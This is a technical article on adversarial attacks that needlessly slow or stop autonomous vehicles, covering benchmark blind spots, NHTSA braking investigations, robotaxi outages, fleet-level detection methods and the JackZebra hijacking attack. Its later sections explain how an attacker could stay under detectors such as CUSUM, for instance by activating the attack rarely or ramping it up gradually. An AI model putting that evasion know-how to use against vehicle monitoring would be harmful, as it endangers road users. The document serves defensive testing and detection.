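Some commercial test software checks for slow driving directly. Foretellix's *slow driving checker* warns when a car stays below a set share of the speed limit, by default 75%. On a road with a 30 km/h limit, it would flag the half-speed car, which drives at 14.4 km/h. A car that lost 7% of its speed would drive at 26.8 km/h, too fast to trigger a warning. The checker filters out stopped vehicles to avoid false alarms, so detecting needless stops requires another check.

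### What papers report first

Papers often put first the measures that miss the half-speed car. Yang and colleagues call the Bench2Drive driving score and success rate primary indicators, and efficiency and comfort secondary ones. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists only success rate and driving score in its main Bench2Drive comparison of 19 models. The word "efficient" in its full title refers to computing time. Koran and colleagues also report only success rate and driving score for Bench2Drive.

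A reader of such a table can't tell a fast model from a slow one. ThinkTwice beats VAD by 20 points on driving score, but it drives at 69% of the speed of traffic, while VAD drives at 158%. These speeds don't show which model is better, since VAD may be driving too fast. An attack that slowed VAD might raise its driving score by giving it more time to react.

Across the eight models that Wang and colleagues compared, progress in NAVSIM was the single component that best predicted the Bench2Drive driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.83, against 0.45 for avoiding collisions. This correlation between models doesn't show that the score would fall if one model drove the same routes more slowly. It could arise because better models both plan further ahead and complete more routes.

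### How a composite score hides the cause of a fall

In the AD² experiment, two equal falls in driving score had opposite causes. Such causes can also cancel out. On Longest6 v2, a benchmark with long routes, Ling and colleagues report:

| Model | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 22 | 70% | 0.38 |
| CriticVLA | 34 | 66% | 0.55 |
| BLUE | 36 | 84% | 0.43 |

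CriticVLA scores 12 points more than SimLingo although it completes less of the route. CriticVLA and BLUE score almost the same, but BLUE completes much more of the route and loses more points for infractions. An attack could therefore make a model complete less of the route without changing its score, if the model also committed fewer infractions.

When a score is reported without its components, it is easy to misjudge why a model scored as it did. SafeDrive ranks third of eight models in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which they say triggers timeouts and slow-driving penalties, but the protocol they describe for these figures omits the slow-driving penalty. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM, yet had higher driving scores in Bench2Drive. Timeouts may have lowered SafeDrive's score, but confirming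 this would require a list of its infractions and unfinished routes.

### Why detection accuracy is a poor proxy

Many attack papers report only how far an object detector's accuracy falls. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether this drop predicts the effect on driving. They attacked two detectors on 600 real street scenes and passed the detected objects to a planner, which had to reach an area 15 metres ahead in the same lane or an adjacent one.

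One step of a PGD attack reduced the DSGN detector's average precision on the easiest objects from 70.9% to 22.0%. When the car kept to its lane, the share of scenes with a collision-free plan went from 95.8% to 96.0%. After three steps, precision was almost zero, and the share of collision-free plans was back at 95.8%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack mostly created phantom objects at the roadside, which count as detection errors but didn't block the car's path.

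The opposite happened with Stereo R-CNN, the other detector. An adversarial patch placed in the part of the image where the car was heading lowered its precision only from 56.5% to 47.8%, but the share of collision-free plans fell from 95.3% to 54.7%. Zhang and colleagues call this share the safe driving rate and calculate it as

$$m_{\text{safe}} = m_{\text{plan}}\,(1-m_{\text{collision}})$$

where $m_{\text{plan}}$ is the share of scenes for which the planner finds any trajectory, and $m_{\text{collision}}$ is the share of those trajectories that end in a collision. The components show what happened. Out of every 100 scenes, the number without a trajectory rose from about 4 to 42, while the number with a collision rose from about 1 to 3. Nearly the whole fall in "safe driving" came from the planner finding no way forward.

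Zhang and colleagues treat a missing trajectory as a safety risk, but their test doesn't simulate what the car does next. If the car falls back to standing still, it would stop needlessly, and an experiment designed to measure danger would mostly have measured something closer to an efficiency attack.

The harmless result for DSGN may not hold for other planners either. In the PlanFuzz tests, Apollo and Autoware stopped for real objects beside an empty lane, so roadside phantoms might stop them too. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure speed or trip time, so a planner that avoided every phantom by driving more slowly would have looked unaffected.

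### What to report

A test for efficiency attacks should report four results next to the usual scores:

- speed at each point on the route, relative to the paired baseline run
- added trip time, in seconds and as a percentage
- needless stops per kilometre
- the share of trips that fail

Speed loss and added time aren't interchangeable. If a car loses a fraction $\ell$ of its speed over the whole route, the trip takes longer by

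$$\frac{T_1}{T_0}-1 = \frac{\ell}{1-\ell}.$$

A 7% speed loss adds about 8% to the trip time, and a 50% loss doubles it. The disputed fall in speed from 28 to 13 in the road-friction experiment would add 115%. These figures assume that the loss is constant throughout the trip. A car that drives at half speed for half the distance has an average speed loss of 25% over the distance. A constant 25% loss would make the trip 33% longer, but this trip takes 50% longer. Testers should therefore measure trip time directly.

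A stop is needless if the car kept moving at that place in the baseline run and no red light, queue or real obstacle explains the difference. Testers should subtract the rate of such stops in the repeated runs without an attack. They should also report failed trips separately, because a car that stops for good after 100 metres never arrives but has made only one needless stop.

Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of driving. The Bench2Drive routes total about 33 kilometres. If a car makes no needless stops in one full pass, the true rate could still be as high as one every 11 kilometres. If none of the 220 trips fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.4%.

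Each result also needs a measure of its spread. Yang and colleagues ran CriticVLA three times and report an efficiency of 269.24 with a spread of 2.59. A 7% loss would lower this by about 19 points, so a few runs might be enough to detect it. Smaller or less regular losses need a paired analysis like the one Koran and colleagues used for driving scores. They drove 20 routes three times with each model, averaged the results for each route, and compared the models route by route with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh the others, so it works on skewed data. It detected an improvement of only 0.63 points (p = 0.016). A tester could apply the same method to added trip time.

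The same table should list collisions and the distance driven. A car that hardly moves will rarely crash, so without the distance, readers could mistake a low number of collisions for safe driving.

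## Judging the harm: what unnecessary slowness costs and when it is dangerous

Many engineers would gladly accept an error that slows a car over one that makes it dangerous, because a refund can make up for a late arrival but not for a fatal crash. Lower speed also reduces a car's kinetic energy in a collision, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ for mass $m$ and speed $v$. Driving 7% slower cuts that energy by about 14%, and driving at half speed cuts it by 75%. When a driverless car can't determine what to do, it usually stops.

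Regulators also act against cars that aren't cautious enough. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Waymo robotaxis that had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo had already recalled its software over this, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix. A company in that position has good reason to make its cars stop more readily.

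This case for slowness covers only what the car might hit. It leaves out other vehicles, which can hit a slow car from behind or get stuck behind it. The danger depends mainly on whether the car slows gradually or brakes suddenly, and on where it ends up.

### Steady slowness and sudden braking

In a rear-end crash, the difference between the two speeds matters more than either speed alone. If two cars of equal mass $m$ collide and move on together, the energy that goes into damage is

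$$E = \tfrac{1}{4}\,m\,(v_r - v_f)^2$$

where $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. On a motorway where traffic moves at 100 km/h, a car slowed by 7% drives at 93 km/h, and a driver who fails to notice hits it with a difference of 7 km/h. If the car has stopped, the difference is 100 km/h and the energy is about 200 times as large.

Drivers behind a slowing car also need time to react. Suppose the following driver brakes in exactly the same way as the car ahead, but $\tau$ seconds later. If the front car loses speed $\Delta v$, the gap between them shrinks by

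$$\Delta v \cdot \tau.$$

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), if the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a 7% slowdown shortens the gap between the cars by 3 metres in that time. A drop of 20 mph shortens it by 13 metres, and a full stop by 45. A driver 30 metres behind can cope with the first two but will hit a car that stops.

Abruptness doesn't appear in the formula because both cars are assumed to brake equally hard. In practice, if the car ahead slows gently, the driver behind can brake harder and recover some of the gap. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the driver behind can't do this, and a lorry or motorcycle may not even be able to brake as hard.

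A false snow report that slows the vehicle gradually is therefore unlikely to cause a rear-end crash. It may still lead other drivers to overtake where they otherwise wouldn't, and investigations of sudden braking don't measure that risk.

### What the braking investigations found

The largest body of evidence on needless braking concerns faults in cars with a human driver. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that Teslas slowed for no visible reason while Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or adaptive cruise control was active, a fault widely known as phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records that the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without a recall. The investigation covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

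Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speeds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. That is a deceleration of between 1.5 m/s², which is mild, and 8.9 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres. The cars didn't stop or leave their lanes, and NHTSA concluded that the gap to the vehicle behind didn't shrink enough to cause a collision. It cited a "low demonstrated hazard" but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

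This is good evidence that a brief, partial slowdown rarely causes a crash when someone is at the wheel. Drivers who complained typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. An empty robotaxi has nobody to do that, so the same error could last longer.

Harder braking has a worse record. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by vehicles from Zoox, a robotaxi company that had only 258 vehicles when NHTSA examined them. All four collisions involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox admitted in its recall that the software might have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA closed the case in March 2025 after Zoox updated the software.

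Cars run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, sometimes braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. When NHTSA (2022) opened its investigation, it had three reports of this, and in each case the road user then hit the car. NHTSA later analysed 7,632 hard braking events and linked ten crashes to them, or about one crash per 760 events. The count of events includes any braking above a set threshold, so some of the braking may have been justified. NHTSA closed the investigation with a recall and recorded four injuries.

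Two investigations of Honda cars concern automatic emergency braking, which brakes a human-driven car to prevent an imminent collision. For the Accord and CR-V, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to needless braking. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists three crashes and eight injuries.

| Vehicles | Reports or braking events | Crashes | Injuries | Outcome |
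|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | About 25,900 reports | 0 | 0 | Closed in 2026 without a recall |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | 93 incidents | Upgraded to an engineering analysis |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 reports | 3 | 8 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis |
| Zoox robotaxis | Not stated | 4 | 3 | Recall, closed in 2025 |
| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632 hard braking events | 10 | 4 | Recall, closed in 2024 |

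NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed the Accord and CR-V investigation. In July 2026, Honda's *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* offered owners a fix for "unexpected vehicle deceleration", which it attributed to software programming. Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that a jury nevertheless sided with Honda in a lawsuit brought by owners.

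The rows don't give comparable crash rates. Robotaxi companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, while many of the other cases come from owners who chose to complain, and owners who have had a crash are more likely to complain. The documents also don't compare the cars with human drivers over the same distance. But the contrast between the Tesla complaints and the rest fits the arithmetic, which suggests that losing some speed is much less dangerous than braking hard in front of someone.

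### Cars that stop and stay there

A stationary car may pose less of a crash risk than one that is braking. The closing document on Cruise, reproduced in *Cruise closes one robotaxi investigation with a recall* (2024), treats immobilized cars separately from hard braking. None of the immobilizations that NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or an injury. The agency thought the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how visible it was, and noted that the hazard lights came on automatically. Stopping on a motorway slip road at night would be riskier than stopping on a city street.

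The largest recent stoppage partly tested this. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a fault, not an attack. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police started receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers to the scene, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). There were no reports of injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions online videos of other vehicles running into some of the stalled cars. None of these accounts links the outage to the flaws PlanFuzz found in Baidu's open-source Apollo planner.

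In San Francisco, a power cut in late December 2025 switched off traffic lights, and Waymos stopped and backed up at junctions. This was also a fault, set off by an unusual but real situation. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the city's head of emergency management later told a hearing that police had to help clear the cars from at least four junctions. One of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked to be able to move the cars themselves, and that it didn't want this to become the default.

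Delays can do the most harm to people who are nowhere near the car. Futurism also describes a Waymo that froze across a street in Austin while an ambulance was on its way to a mass shooting, so the ambulance had to reverse and take another route. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* reports that on 14 September 2026 an empty Waymo got into a standoff with a fire engine in the same city, and a human supervisor had to step in. Both incidents look like faults, and neither account mentions an attack.

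In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target. The letter describes two opposite errors. Some cars blocked ambulances and firefighters, while others drove into active emergency scenes or failed to react to flares and traffic cones. Only the blocking could be evidence that excessive caution is harmful, and those cars may have blocked the way for some other reason.

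The cause of a delay isn't always known. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a Motor1.com article, describes a driver who was stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light for 50 minutes and finally called the police. Such cases may become more common as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for.

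In San Francisco in 2023, activists also deliberately stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets as a protest. This involved no adversarial perturbation, since the cone was real and a car with a cone on its bonnet arguably should stop. None of the sources on the other stoppages attributes them to an adversarial perturbation either.

### Who might want to slow a car down

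Wan and colleagues suggest several possible motives for an attack. A competitor could damage a robotaxi company's reputation and revenue by making its service unreliable. Someone with political or financial aims could disrupt a city's traffic, much as attackers take websites offline. The paper doesn't document an attack of either kind. A political motive is more plausible than a competitor's, because people with a grievance against robotaxis have already acted on it in the cone protests.

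Some people might exploit a car's caution without wanting to harm anyone. Wan and colleagues cite reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that human drivers "bullied" their cars. One Waymo struggled to pull away from stop signs because passing drivers, who were only trying to get ahead, took advantage of its caution.

An attack can also be cheap. The mirrors that Yahia and colleagues used to create phantom obstacles cost about 60 dollars, and a cardboard box costs nothing. An attacker could deny that the act was deliberate. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers behind PlanFuzz, told Bell, a writer at the University of California, Irvine, that vehicles can't distinguish an object left by accident from one left as part of an attack.

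Wan and colleagues warn that an attacker could pick places where a stop does the most damage, such as motorway ramps or the roads outside police and fire stations. Remote operators may not be able to end the stop quickly. When traffic cones left the Waymo car stuck, its two requests for remote help made things worse, and a crew had to drive out to it.

### How one stopped car becomes a queue

A simple queueing calculation shows how many other people a stopped car delays. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour travel along a road with two lanes in their direction, which together can carry 3,000. A robotaxi stops in one lane, and the other carries only 1,200 an hour because drivers have to merge. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

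The queue grows by 800 vehicles an hour, so after 10 minutes it contains about 133. Once the robotaxi moves, the queue shrinks by 1,000 vehicles an hour and takes another 8 minutes to clear. The total delay is

$$D = \frac{t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{(q-c_b)(c-c_b)}{c-q}$$

where $t$ is how long the car blocks the lane, $q$ is the flow of traffic, $c$ is the normal capacity and $c_b$ is the capacity during the blockage. For these figures it comes to 20 vehicle-hours, which is the same as delaying 120 vehicles by 10 minutes each.

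The total delay grows with the square of the time the car is stopped, so clearing it quickly matters a great deal. A 3-minute stop would cause less than 2 vehicle-hours of delay. A 50-minute stop would cause 500 if nobody took another route, though in practice many drivers would. At night, with 1,000 vehicles an hour, the remaining lane could carry all the traffic and no queue would form.

The number of stopped cars matters less than their positions. A second robotaxi directly behind the first adds almost nothing to the delay. If it stops alongside the first and blocks the other lane, $c_b$ falls to zero and a 10-minute stop causes 83 vehicle-hours of delay instead of 20. Stops on neighbouring roads can also worsen each other's delays, because a queue of 133 vehicles in two lanes is nearly 500 metres long and may reach back through a junction.

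A car that drives slowly at a steady speed delays far fewer people. Suppose traffic moves at 80 km/h, with a vehicle every 6 seconds, along 5 kilometres of single-lane road where nobody can overtake. A car that drives 7% slower arrives 17 seconds late and delays the next two vehicles by a total of about 16 seconds. At half speed, it would delay about 37 vehicles by a total of just over an hour.

### A severity scale for testers

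The scale below is a proposal, not an industry standard, and the boundaries are judgement calls. It rates five properties of a slowdown:

| Property | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed lost | Under 10% | 10–50% | Over 50%, or a full stop |
| Deceleration | Under 2 m/s² | 2–4 m/s² | Over 4 m/s² |
| Place | Car park or quiet street | Busy street, or a road where nobody can pass | Motorway, slip road, junction, or entrance to a fire station or hospital |
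| Duration | Under 1 minute | 1–10 minutes | Over 10 minutes, or until someone intervenes |
| Vehicles affected | One | Several on the same route | Much of a fleet |

Testers should report the five ratings separately. Adding them up would hide the worst cases, since an abrupt stop on a motorway can kill someone even if it lasts only 20 seconds and affects one car. Four of the cases described so far would rate as follows:

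| Case | Speed lost | Deceleration | Place | Duration | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False snow report on a motorway, 7% loss | Low | Not tested | High | As long as the attack lasts | Low |
| Typical Tesla complaint | Medium | Low to high | High | Low | Low |
| Boxes beside a single-lane road | High | Not reported | Medium | High | Medium |
| Wuhan outage | High | Not reported | High | High | High |

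The boxes rate higher than the false snow report on the number of vehicles affected because they stay in place and could stop every passing car that uses the same planner. The digital attack needs access to each car's camera data. A tester can rate this property by repeating the same trigger with different starting positions and speeds and counting how many runs it affects.

A team deciding what to fix first should start with anything that causes a large loss of speed or hard braking in a high-risk place, because people could get hurt. Long stops that a single object could cause in many cars come next. A small, gradual loss of speed can usually wait, unless it affects a whole fleet every day.

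## Noticing an attack on vehicles in service

Somebody usually notices at once when a driverless car crashes, and the damage gives the operator, the police or a regulator a known time and place to look up in the records. Nobody has a reason to check the records when a car takes 38 seconds to cover a stretch that should take 35. The loss is a difference from the baseline speed, which nobody observes on a public road because the car makes each trip only once. A delay can also always be explained innocently by a damp road, heavy traffic or the car giving a cyclist room.

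An operator has to infer an attack from large numbers of trips, from checks inside the car, or from complaints, because it can't run the same trip with and without the attack as a tester with a simulator can.

### What a finite record can prove

Computer scientists' distinction between safety and liveness properties describes part of this problem precisely. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

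For a safety property $P$, every run $\sigma$ that violates it does so at an identifiable point. Once the first $i$ states $\sigma_i$ have occurred, no continuation $\beta$ can repair the damage:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

For a liveness property, no finite record $\alpha$ is ever beyond repair, because some continuation would still satisfy the property:

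$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

A recording that ends in a collision proves a violation of the safety property "the car never hits anything". But a recording of a car standing still for half an hour doesn't prove a violation of the liveness property "the car eventually arrives", since the car might drive on in the next second. Wan and colleagues therefore had to read Autoware's code to be sure that their stopped car would never move.

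The stop-sign flaw in Apollo shows the difference between safety and liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider list first-come-first-served as a safety property and guaranteed service, meaning that every request is eventually met, as a liveness property. A car that waits for a parked bicycle to go first satisfies first-come-first-served but violates guaranteed service, because its own turn never comes.

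A deadline makes it possible to prove from the record that a car was too slow. "The car arrives within 40 minutes" is a safety property, because once 40 minutes have passed without an arrival, the violation is final. Whoever chooses the deadline has to allow for traffic jams, or each one will raise an alarm, but an attacker can use that extra time to delay the car without raising one. CARLA's three-minute limit for blocked cars is a deadline of this kind.

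For slower cruising, the requirement is that the car drive no slower than it would have without the attack. This compares two runs, only one of which took place, so it isn't a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and the record of a single trip can't show whether it was met, with or without a deadline. The operator has to use other trips to estimate how fast the car would have driven.

### How many trips it takes to see a slowdown

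The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that trip speeds average 28 with a standard deviation of 6, and that the operator knows the average well from past records. The operator wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real fall 90% of the time. For a fall of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of trips needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

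where 1.645 and 1.282 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 90%.

It takes about 77 trips to detect a fall of 2, which is about what the table in the road-friction experiment shows for Carla. A fall of 15, the size of the disputed drop from 28 to 13, takes only 2 trips. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would therefore choose the smaller fall and sustain it for a long time.

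These numbers apply only if every trip in the sample is under attack. If the attack affects one trip in 50, a fall of 2 on those trips lowers the fleet's average by only 0.04, and the formula gives about 193,000 trips. A fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day would collect that many in ten days, but the formula is also valid only if trips vary independently. They don't, because rain, a public holiday or a software update that makes the cars more cautious slows every car in the city at once. If the average for a whole day varies with a standard deviation of just 1 for such reasons, establishing a fall of 0.04 would take more than 14 years, however many trips the fleet makes.

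### Comparing trips at the same place

Averaging over the whole fleet dilutes the signal but does not remove it. If all the affected trips pass the same bend, the operator can compare speeds on that bend with earlier speeds there. The fall is then 2 again, and 77 passes are enough to detect it. If one trip in 50 uses the bend, the fleet makes 400 passes a day, so detection would take about five hours.

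Comparing passes at the same place also removes the variation between fast and slow roads. If the standard deviation at one place is 3 instead of 6, about 19 passes are enough.

Checking each place separately means running more tests, which produces more false alarms. An operator who checks 1,000 places at the 5% level should expect 50 false alarms per round. Tightening the level to 1 in 20,000 for each place keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round at about 5%, but raises the number of passes required from 77 to about 241. Detecting the attack from the fleet average would still take 800 times as many.

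Grouping trips by place helps the operator notice attacks that use a roadside object, such as a cardboard box or a mirror. A digital attack on one car's camera moves with the car, so the operator should also group trips by vehicle. Grouping them by software version as well helps separate attacks from the effects of updates. None of these groupings would help if an attacker spread the affected trips at random over cars and places.

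### A running test

A test on a fixed batch of trips has an awkward feature in service, because nobody knows when an attack will start. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a standard method in industrial quality control, updates a running total after every trip instead. For an expected speed of 28 and a fall of 2, the total after trip $t$ is

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + (28 - x_t) - 1\bigr)$$

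where $x_t$ is the speed on that trip. Each slow trip adds to the total and each fast trip reduces it, though never below zero. The 1 is an allowance, set at half the fall the operator wants to catch, and it makes the total drift back towards zero when nothing is wrong. Under attack, the total climbs by 1 per trip on average until it passes a threshold and sets off the alarm.

With the standard deviation of 6 from before, a standard approximation gives these averages:

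| Threshold | Passes between false alarms | Passes before a fall of 2 sets off the alarm | Passes before a fall of 15 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1,000 | 56 | 5 |
| 148 | 100,000 | 137 | 11 |

At 1,000 places with 400 passes each per day, the lower threshold would produce 400 false alarms a day, which nobody would investigate. The higher threshold would produce four. Detection would take about two and a half times as long, but the system would still detect the fall of 2 within a working day.

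An attacker could evade CUSUM by activating the attack on only one pass in ten. The average speed at that place would then fall by 0.2, which is less than the allowance, so the total would mostly stay low. If the operator keeps updating the expected speed from recent trips, an attack that begins gently and grows can also go unnoticed, because the slowed trips become part of the expected speed. A box that has stood by the road since before the records began is hard to notice too, because the expected speed has included its effect from the start. A fixed reference period helps, and so does a comparison with human drivers on the same stretch.

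Comparing its cars with other traffic is probably the best way for an operator to judge whether a slowdown is justified. If everyone slows down at the same bend, the cause is likely a real condition on the road, but if only the operator's cars do, the cause lies in those cars or in something that affects only them. A slow car can hold up the vehicles behind it, so the comparison needs vehicles that passed before it or in another lane. Comparing two robotaxis with the same software is much less useful, because the same trigger is likely to slow both.

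The operator should separately count trips that never finish, as in a simulator test. Otherwise, a place where cars get stuck may look faster than it is.

### Checks inside the car

Trip statistics can show where cars are slow, but not why. To find the cause, the operator needs a record of what limited the speed at each moment: an obstacle, a sign, a predicted cut-in, or the estimated grip. If the log attributes a low speed to snow on a warm afternoon, that entry alone is enough to show that something is wrong. The operator also has to keep the sensor data long enough to investigate. If the alarm comes after 137 passes and the cars overwrite their camera frames every night, the evidence from the first passes may be gone.

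Comparing sensors can reveal a possible attack during the trip. For example, the camera may detect snow when the temperature is too high for it, or the lidar may detect a vehicle that doesn't appear in the camera image. Such a disagreement doesn't prove an attack, since fog, glare and dirt cause them every day. These false alarms are less of a problem for noticing attacks than for driving, because the car can record a disagreement without acting on it, and the operator can later look for places where disagreements cluster.

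Cross-checking the sensors will not find the flaws that PlanFuzz found, because the sensors agree and the error is in the planner's rules. An operator could instead check the logs against PlanFuzz's planning invariants. If a car stopped although every recorded object met the constraints for driving on, the stop is worth investigating. This check would miss a phantom object in the lane, which gives the planner a valid reason to stop, but the cross-check would catch it because the other sensors would not detect the object.

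Residual tests use physics in place of a second sensor. A model predicts the next measurement $\hat{y}_t$ from the car's last known state and the commands it has received, and the test looks at the difference from the actual measurement:

$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad g_t = r_t^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1} r_t$$

$\Sigma$ describes how much the residual $r_t$ normally varies, so $g_t$ measures the residual's size relative to ordinary noise. A detector raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this a chi-squared detector, after the distribution that $g_t$ follows when the noise is Gaussian and nothing is wrong.

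In the false snow case, a residual on speed would show nothing, because the controller asks for a low speed and the car drives at it. A residual on the car's behaviour in bends could reveal the error. A tyre needs a much smaller slip angle on a dry road than on snow to produce the same sideways force, so the car would respond to steering more sharply than it could on snow. On a straight road there is hardly any sideways force to measure, so the test has to wait for the next bend.

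### What no detector can see

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to stay below its threshold. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, studied how far this can go, and defined stealth without reference to any particular detector. A detector can only work with differences between the data it receives under attack and the data it receives otherwise. If $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of the two, one measure of the difference is their total variation distance:

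$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

No detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.02, a detector that raises false alarms 1% of the time will catch at most 3% of attacks.

In the earlier example, with a fall of 2 and a standard deviation of 6, the distance for a single trip is 0.13, so no test on that one speed can do much better than guessing. Over 77 trips, the distance rises to 0.86. The test in the example had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The difference, 0.85, is just below that limit, so a better test on the same speeds would gain almost nothing. Improving detection would require more trips, less noise or different data.

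Khazraei and colleagues considered an attacker who can change both the camera images and the other sensors' readings by any amount. The attacker knows how the vehicle moves and supplies images of a plausible false state, such as a different position in the lane. Under certain conditions, this attacker can force the system into an unsafe state while evading every possible detector. If the attacker also has a very accurate estimate of the vehicle's true state, the probability of staying hidden can come arbitrarily close to one. Without that estimate, the attacker faces a trade-off between doing damage and staying hidden.

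These results concern dangerous attacks, whose damage depends on how fast the vehicle would drift off course if left uncontrolled. A needless slowdown involves no such drift, so the results don't prove that an efficiency attack can evade every detector. Nobody seems to have worked out the corresponding limits for lost speed.

Khazraei and colleagues note that a stealthy attacker may have to falsify other sensors besides the camera, which is much harder than putting up a sticker. This is a reason to keep cross-checking the sensors. They also point out that most detectors could spot an adversarial patch designed only for maximum disruption, so crude attacks are worth looking for even if perfect ones would get through.

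### Attack fingerprints on small cars

A detector that could name the kind of attack would help an operator respond. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, looked for recognizable patterns, which they call fingerprints, on small camera-guided robot cars driving at 1 to 2 m/s. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack, with ten runs per attack. They measured how far the steering departed from normal, how much longer each frame took to process, and how the frame rate changed:

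| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| PGD | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Altered steering commands | 0.72 | +2% | 0% |
| Delayed camera frames | 0.07 | +1,317% | −75% |
| Dropped camera frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | −6.5% | +4% |

It is plausible that attacks on what the car sees generally change its steering, while attacks on timing change its frame rate. But the most striking sign of an attack, the large slowdown under PGD, was a result of the experimental setup, in which the car's own computer had to calculate the perturbation while driving. A universal perturbation prepared in advance would not cause this slowdown.

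Some of the patterns also vary a lot between runs. For altered steering commands, the standard deviation of the steering measure (0.71) is as large as its average, and for delayed frames, the standard deviation of the processing time is larger than its average. Nguyen and colleagues didn't build or test a detector, so they report no rates of correct identifications or false alarms.

Speed isn't one of the three measures, although the car's software logged it. A false snow report would leave the steering, processing time and frame rate unchanged, so in this scheme an efficiency attack could look exactly like normal driving. Anyone who repeats the experiment could easily add speed relative to a reference run, but the runs would also have to last longer than 8 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues leave "adaptive, low-and-slow threats" to future work, meaning attacks that proceed slowly through small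 changes.

### A hijacked car that drives well

JackZebra, an attack on a car's route, shows how little a car's driving style can reveal that it is under attack. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), by Sun, Li and colleagues, the attacker's vehicle drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim and uses a screen on its rear to show adversarial patches that make the victim steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear-facing camera captures the victim's response, and software uses it to choose the next patch. The attacker wants to bring the victim to a chosen destination rather than slow it down, but like an efficiency attack, JackZebra avoids any crash that would draw attention.

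In Carla, the attack diverted two end-to-end models, SimLingo and TCP, on 34 of 39 routes each. Sun and colleagues then compared SimLingo's driving under attack with its driving when they simply told it to take the same route:

| Measure | Normal driving | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, average count | 97 | 44 |
| Curvature of the path | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Steering reversals | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Red-light violations | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
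| Stop-sign violations | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The braking counts are so high that they may refer to simulator steps instead of separate events. Either way, a monitor that looks for jerky driving would have rated the hijacked car as the smoother one. The victim was following a vehicle that kept a steady distance, and the attacker switched the screen off at red lights and let the victim obey them on its own. Of these measures, only the two stop-sign violations gave any outward sign of the attack. Both times the victim stopped behind the attacker's vehicle but did not stop again at the line.

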